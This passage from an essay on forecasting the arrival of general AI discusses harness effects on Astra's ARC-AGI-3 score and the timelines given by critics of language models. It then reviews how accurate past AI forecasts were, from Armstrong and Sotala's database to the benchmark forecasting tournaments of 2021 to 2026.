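With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on effort, although it did better with none than with a little. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference. This suggests that Astra could work out the games with either, and that its main difficulty with the Standard harness was retaining what it had worked out. OpenAI had made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

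Which score matters depends on what a forecaster wants to know. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also treats every company's models alike. An employer who can supply the memory software has more reason to look at the 99.9%. Measuring progress requires comparing scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the outlet's own earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still eight times as high.

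Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% a week later. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, solved 78% of ARC-AGI-2 in October and scored under 6% on ARC-AGI-3, so doing well on one version does not guarantee doing well on the next.

### What each side concluded from Astra

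OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize praising how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun, and ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that this was a claim about how people might later see the moment, and that OpenAI did not officially declare it had built AGI.

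ARC Prize called Astra a step change but not AGI. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover only a narrow range of skills. Unlike most real work, the games have fixed rules and closed goals. ARC Prize had set the same standard when it launched the test, saying that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet also said then that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

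Before the launch, however, ARC Prize wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is direct evidence against the claim that systems built on language models must learn new tasks less efficiently than people. It applies only to learning within a game, since Astra's weights did not change and the test did not require it to keep a skill for months.

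Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model looked like a genuine advance and also claimed it as support for his own view. Astra had kept notes in its own compact code, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded changes to two mechanisms in a game. ARC Prize described these notes as a symbolic world model, which Marcus had been saying for nearly a decade that AI needed. He thought the main unknown was how robust the ability was, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

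Marcus can fairly claim to have identified a useful ability, but it is harder to say whether he was also right about the method. If Astra learned to write symbols through ordinary training, a neural network acquired the ability without a separate symbolic component, much as supporters of scaling would expect. If OpenAI built such a component, the case for hybrids is stronger. Marcus complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked, and without that information they can't use Astra to settle the question.

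Sarma and colleagues had suggested that strong performance on unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps would support the view that current methods suffice. Astra's result is evidence of strong performance on unfamiliar problems and, within the games, some evidence of it on questions of cause and effect. A forecaster who had a low p because models could not handle unfamiliar problems should therefore raise it, but one whose doubts concern continual learning has less reason to.

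### Dates from people who doubt the paradigm

Most of these critics have given dates, and the dates are not especially late:

| Critic | When stated | Expected arrival of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton | 2015 | 25% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| LeCun | October 2024 | "Several years if not a decade", possibly much longer |
| Chollet | 2025 | About five years, down from about ten |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | About a decade |
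| Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years |

Marcus gave no date in his response to Astra. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not master most of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. He wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

All the dates in the table come from before ARC-AGI-3, so they do not show how Astra affected anyone's forecast. However, Chollet had earlier halved his estimate after reasoning models began to solve problems he had designed to be hard for language models, and he continued to work on his alternative.

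The critics' dates are later than the AI Futures Project's 2027. But the middle of Sutskever's range is about 2038, and most of the others also centre on a year before 2042, the year by which AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving. The critics are not necessarily more optimistic than the field, because the targets differ and HLMI is a demanding one. Still, doubting language models need not lead to a late date. Each of these critics thinks researchers already know roughly what is missing, which shortens the expected wait if current methods fail.

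That confidence deserves some suspicion, because LeCun, Chollet and Sutskever have all founded companies to pursue their own ideas, and a founder who expected to need fifty years would struggle to raise money. Their methods also lack the long record of steady improvement that lets forecasters extrapolate progress in language models, so the dates they predict depend more on judgement.

Someone who thinks language models are not enough must also believe that a replacement will be slow to find or develop in order to forecast a late date for general AI. Rodney Brooks believes both, and he expects no robot that seems as intelligent as a dog before 2048.

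## How accurate past forecasts were

Nobody can yet check today's forecasts of when general AI will arrive, so researchers have looked for patterns in old predictions and scored shorter-range forecasts of milestones, benchmark results and company revenue. The best-known failed forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s overestimated how fast AI would progress, while many short-range forecasts since 2021 have underestimated it.

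### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, such as the midpoint of a range. When a prediction gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged, since the collection had about as many of one as of the other. He had to interpret some wordings. For example, a 1960 prediction that AI would arrive "within thirty years" could mean 1990 or a range with its midpoint in 1975.

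The resulting dates were often fifty years apart. Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular beliefs about such predictions. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, is that experts expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives the belief little support.

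The second belief is that predictors always place AI 15 to 25 years away, close enough to make their work seem important and far enough that nobody can prove them wrong in mid-career. They found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) were 16 to 25 years ahead, and called this weak evidence. Of the 33 non-expert predictions, 13 fell in the same range. The graphs for the two groups looked almost identical, and both resembled the graph for 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. They concluded that experts had shown no special skill.

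### The spreadsheet error

Four years later Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, noticed that the published spreadsheet does not divide people into experts and non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the spreadsheet has a column for how each person arrived at a date, and one of the eight possible entries is "expert authority". That entry appears for 62 predictions, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that their finding rested on a mistake.

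The entry seems to cover experts who gave a date without a reason and non-experts who relied on experts. An expert who used a model or an argument was therefore grouped with the non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good appear in both groups. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the unreliable 1970 *Life* article, counted as an expert, but the AI theorist Marcus Hutter did not.

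The correction removes the conclusion that experts and non-experts predict alike. The figure of 21 in 62 no longer describes experts either. But the wide spread of dates remains, and so does the cluster in the whole collection, where 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong also sorted the predictions again, using four groups from an edited version of the data:

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
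|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages mean little. The groups still look different, contrary to the original finding, but the AGI researchers were again self-selected for optimism.

### Whose forecasts were collected

Muehlhauser examined who had made 65 individual forecasts from the same original collection. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 came from a close group of futurists who met in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, or corresponded with people who did. Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 supplied 23. Together, these three groups account for about 70% of the forecasts.

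The people who searched for forecasts worked for the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which had ties to two of the groups. It had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from the machine learning community would have found a rather different set of forecasts.

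This sampling rules out most conclusions about research paradigms. The collection has only five forecasts from the founders' generation and none from the builders of expert systems, which is too few to compare symbolic researchers' dates with those of connectionists. The 1990s futurists mostly shared an interest in computer power and read one another's arguments, so their 18 forecasts provide much less evidence than 18 independent opinions would. Kruel's interviewees included a historian and a mathematician as well as AI researchers, and they gave dates in response to questions, whereas Simon and Good volunteered theirs. If the average date differs between two of these groups, the cause could be the paradigm, the decade, the social circle or the way the forecast came about. A larger collection from the same circles would have the same problem.

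### Milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys

Short-range forecasts avoid some of these difficulties because everyone answers the same question and the answer soon becomes known. The 2016 AI Impacts survey, for example, asked about 32 milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the median answers in 2023 and found six forecasts too early and six too late. Respondents had expected AI to write a good school history essay in 2023, which he graded as exactly right. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*, fell outside their 90% range. They had been almost sure that AI would do this by 2023.

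The 2022 survey repeated the questions, and its forecasts look much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived early and none arrived on time or late. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, a program had beaten top poker players in 2019, but respondents forecast that milestone for 2027. ChatGPT reached five others a few months after the survey closed, though respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

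The count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the bias. Almost no forecast from 2022 named a year before 2024, so a milestone could hardly have been late by 2023. The probabilities respondents gave are a fairer test. They had given eight of the nine milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If their probabilities had been accurate, about three of the 32 milestones would have arrived that early, well below eight. However, ChatGPT alone achieved several of the eight, so they are not independent.

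Alexander suspects that many respondents name a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Platt's law, a version of an old joke about fusion power, is that AI is always 30 years away. If respondents had firm dates in mind, they would give the same dates in a later survey unless something had changed. If they always named the same number of years, their dates would move by six years between 2016 and 2022. The date for the median milestone moved by three. This shift is better evidence of such a habit than the cluster in Armstrong and Sotala's data, because a person who sincerely expected AI in 2030 would also have said "twenty years" in 2010.

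Alexander's 2023 grading was also too early to test the longest forecasts. In 2016 respondents expected AI to take until 2066 to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. By 2026 AI systems were producing so many new results that this date looks decades too late, although mathematicians had yet to check many of the proofs.

### Scores on the MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best AI scores on four benchmarks each June from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark. The hardest benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best program at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual score in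 June 2022 was 50.3%.

Google published that result on the day the forecast came due. If it had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked reasonable, but the score would still have come three years earlier than the forecasters expected. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, expecting a score of 57% when the result was about 68%. Progress on recognising actions in video was somewhat faster than they expected. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tests whether an image classifier withstands deliberate attempts to fool it.

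Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which explains some of the misses. But Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record that Steinhardt hired separately, had no such limit and also underestimated progress. The score reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

Forecasts for the next year were more accurate. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt compares his own forecasts with those of several groups. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of his distribution, and Metaculus users did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt ranked AI experts from another tournament above its superforecasters. Those groups had forecast results for 2024, which was still in the future, so he judged them against what Metaculus users expected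 in 2023.

That tournament took place in 2022 with 169 participants. Before learning of the Google result, some superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance to a 2024 score above 55%, a level models passed in 2023. But across all subjects, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Those questions also covered topics such as nuclear weapons and energy, so the result does not show how the groups compare on AI.

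### A tournament with no overall bias

Open Philanthropy commissioned a broader set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked at where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of the probability. Across all questions, the forecasts showed no bias.

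The errors differed by category, though. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers on AI topics. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, but chance could explain that error. Prieto doubts that some of the other measures are very informative about AI. Many of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and counts of papers rise and fall with conference deadlines.

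The forecasts were inaccurate in both directions, and those that were too optimistic were usually far too optimistic. About 70% of the forecasts beat a uniform guess over the allowed range, but their average score was 0.7, compared with 2.2 for similar questions across the site.

### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024 forecasters had seen several years of surprises. The website AI Digest then asked 421 people for forecasts about the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results, which for benchmarks were much closer than Steinhardt's first round:

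| Benchmark | Best score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

RE-Bench is scored on a scale where 1 is the level of a human expert, rather than as a percentage. Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Forecasts of other measures missed by more. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined yearly revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure explains a small part of that gap. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of the chemical, biological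 and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when about 0.6% did.

These respondents were unusual in that most worked or studied in AI but had little experience, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their success in forecasting benchmark results may not carry over to the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

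*AI 2027*, in contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened, and estimates that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The project had expected 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. It had also expected AI to speed up research more than it did, though this gap comes mainly from a lower estimate of the speed-up at the start. OpenAI's revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

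The 65% figure depends on how the graders averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The graders averaged each category first so that those seven would not dominate. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

### Who underestimated progress most

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares how well superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders forecast AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

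Most members of a 2025 forecasting panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

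The largest error was in a forecast about mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. The forecast was probably about 28 years too late, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution.

Todd took part in the debate he is judging, and argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was quite possible. But he counts his own misses, which he attributes to treating a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12%. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so it is closer to a rise from 10% to 20%.

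Forecasters who extend recent gains in percentage points underestimate progress when scores are low. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 5%, up from about 2.6% four months ago, and the odds of solving a problem double every four months. Extending the last gain in percentage points gives a forecast of 12% in a year and 20% in two, while doubling the odds gives 30% and 77%. Near the top of the scale, where gains in percentage points shrink, the same method leads to overestimates. This fits the 2025 forecasts, in which SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark that started above 70% and the only one whose score people overestimated.

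### Whether the errors changed direction

Simon and Newell, working in symbolic AI, predicted that a computer would win the chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. In the deep learning era, models reached 50% on MATH in less than one year, when Steinhardt's forecasters had expected it to take four. These two cases don't establish that forecasts were generally too early under symbolic AI and too late under deep learning, because they differ in more than the paradigm. Simon and Newell were predicting the success of their own approach a decade ahead, whereas Steinhardt's forecasters were extrapolating a benchmark score and had no programs to promote.

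A fairer test compares forecasts of specific milestones from both periods. Some forecasts made before deep learning took over were too late or nearly right. In 1997 Piet Hut thought Go might take a century, but it took 19 years. Kurzweil's 1990 forecast for chess was nearly right. Some forecasts made after deep learning took over were still too early. The 2016 survey came four years after AlexNet, and by 2023 its errors were balanced between too early and too late. Respondents had been too optimistic about folding laundry, and Metaculus users later overestimated progress on several measures.

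The change therefore seems real but narrower than claimed. Since about 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated scores in mathematics, language and computer use, and recently revenue too. The timing suggests that the change came with language models rather than with deep learning as a whole. Even in this period, the AI Futures Project overestimated the pace of progress, using trends from the same models that had surprised other forecasters.

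Selective memory also distorts the comparison. Writers still repeat Simon's 1960 forecast without its context and Minsky's disputed "three to eight years", but rarely mention the many early researchers who gave no date. Recent collections are selective too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks the "loudest" public predictions and had marked only one of five settled ones as correct by August 2026. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions and counts 33 of 69 as full successes. The two rates differ partly because the website tracks bold claims, while the report covers questions expected to be answerable within a year.

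People within the deep learning paradigm can still predict advances too early. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code in the same year, and Geoffrey Hinton thought it would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Musk and Amodei run AI companies, but Hinton's error shows that people can make this mistake without a commercial motive.

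A more basic objection, also raised about Deep Blue, is that success on one test is not general intelligence. Revenue is some evidence that recent surprises extend beyond tests, because customers pay for work they find useful. But Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by 2026, and they were right.

Forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks is also little help in deciding whose date for general AI to trust. In Epoch AI's review, respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

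Until general AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be shown wrong only for being too early. A forecast of 2025 has already failed, but it is too soon to judge a forecast of 2061. If general AI arrives in 2030, the 2025 forecast will have been five years too early and the 2061 forecast 31 years too late.
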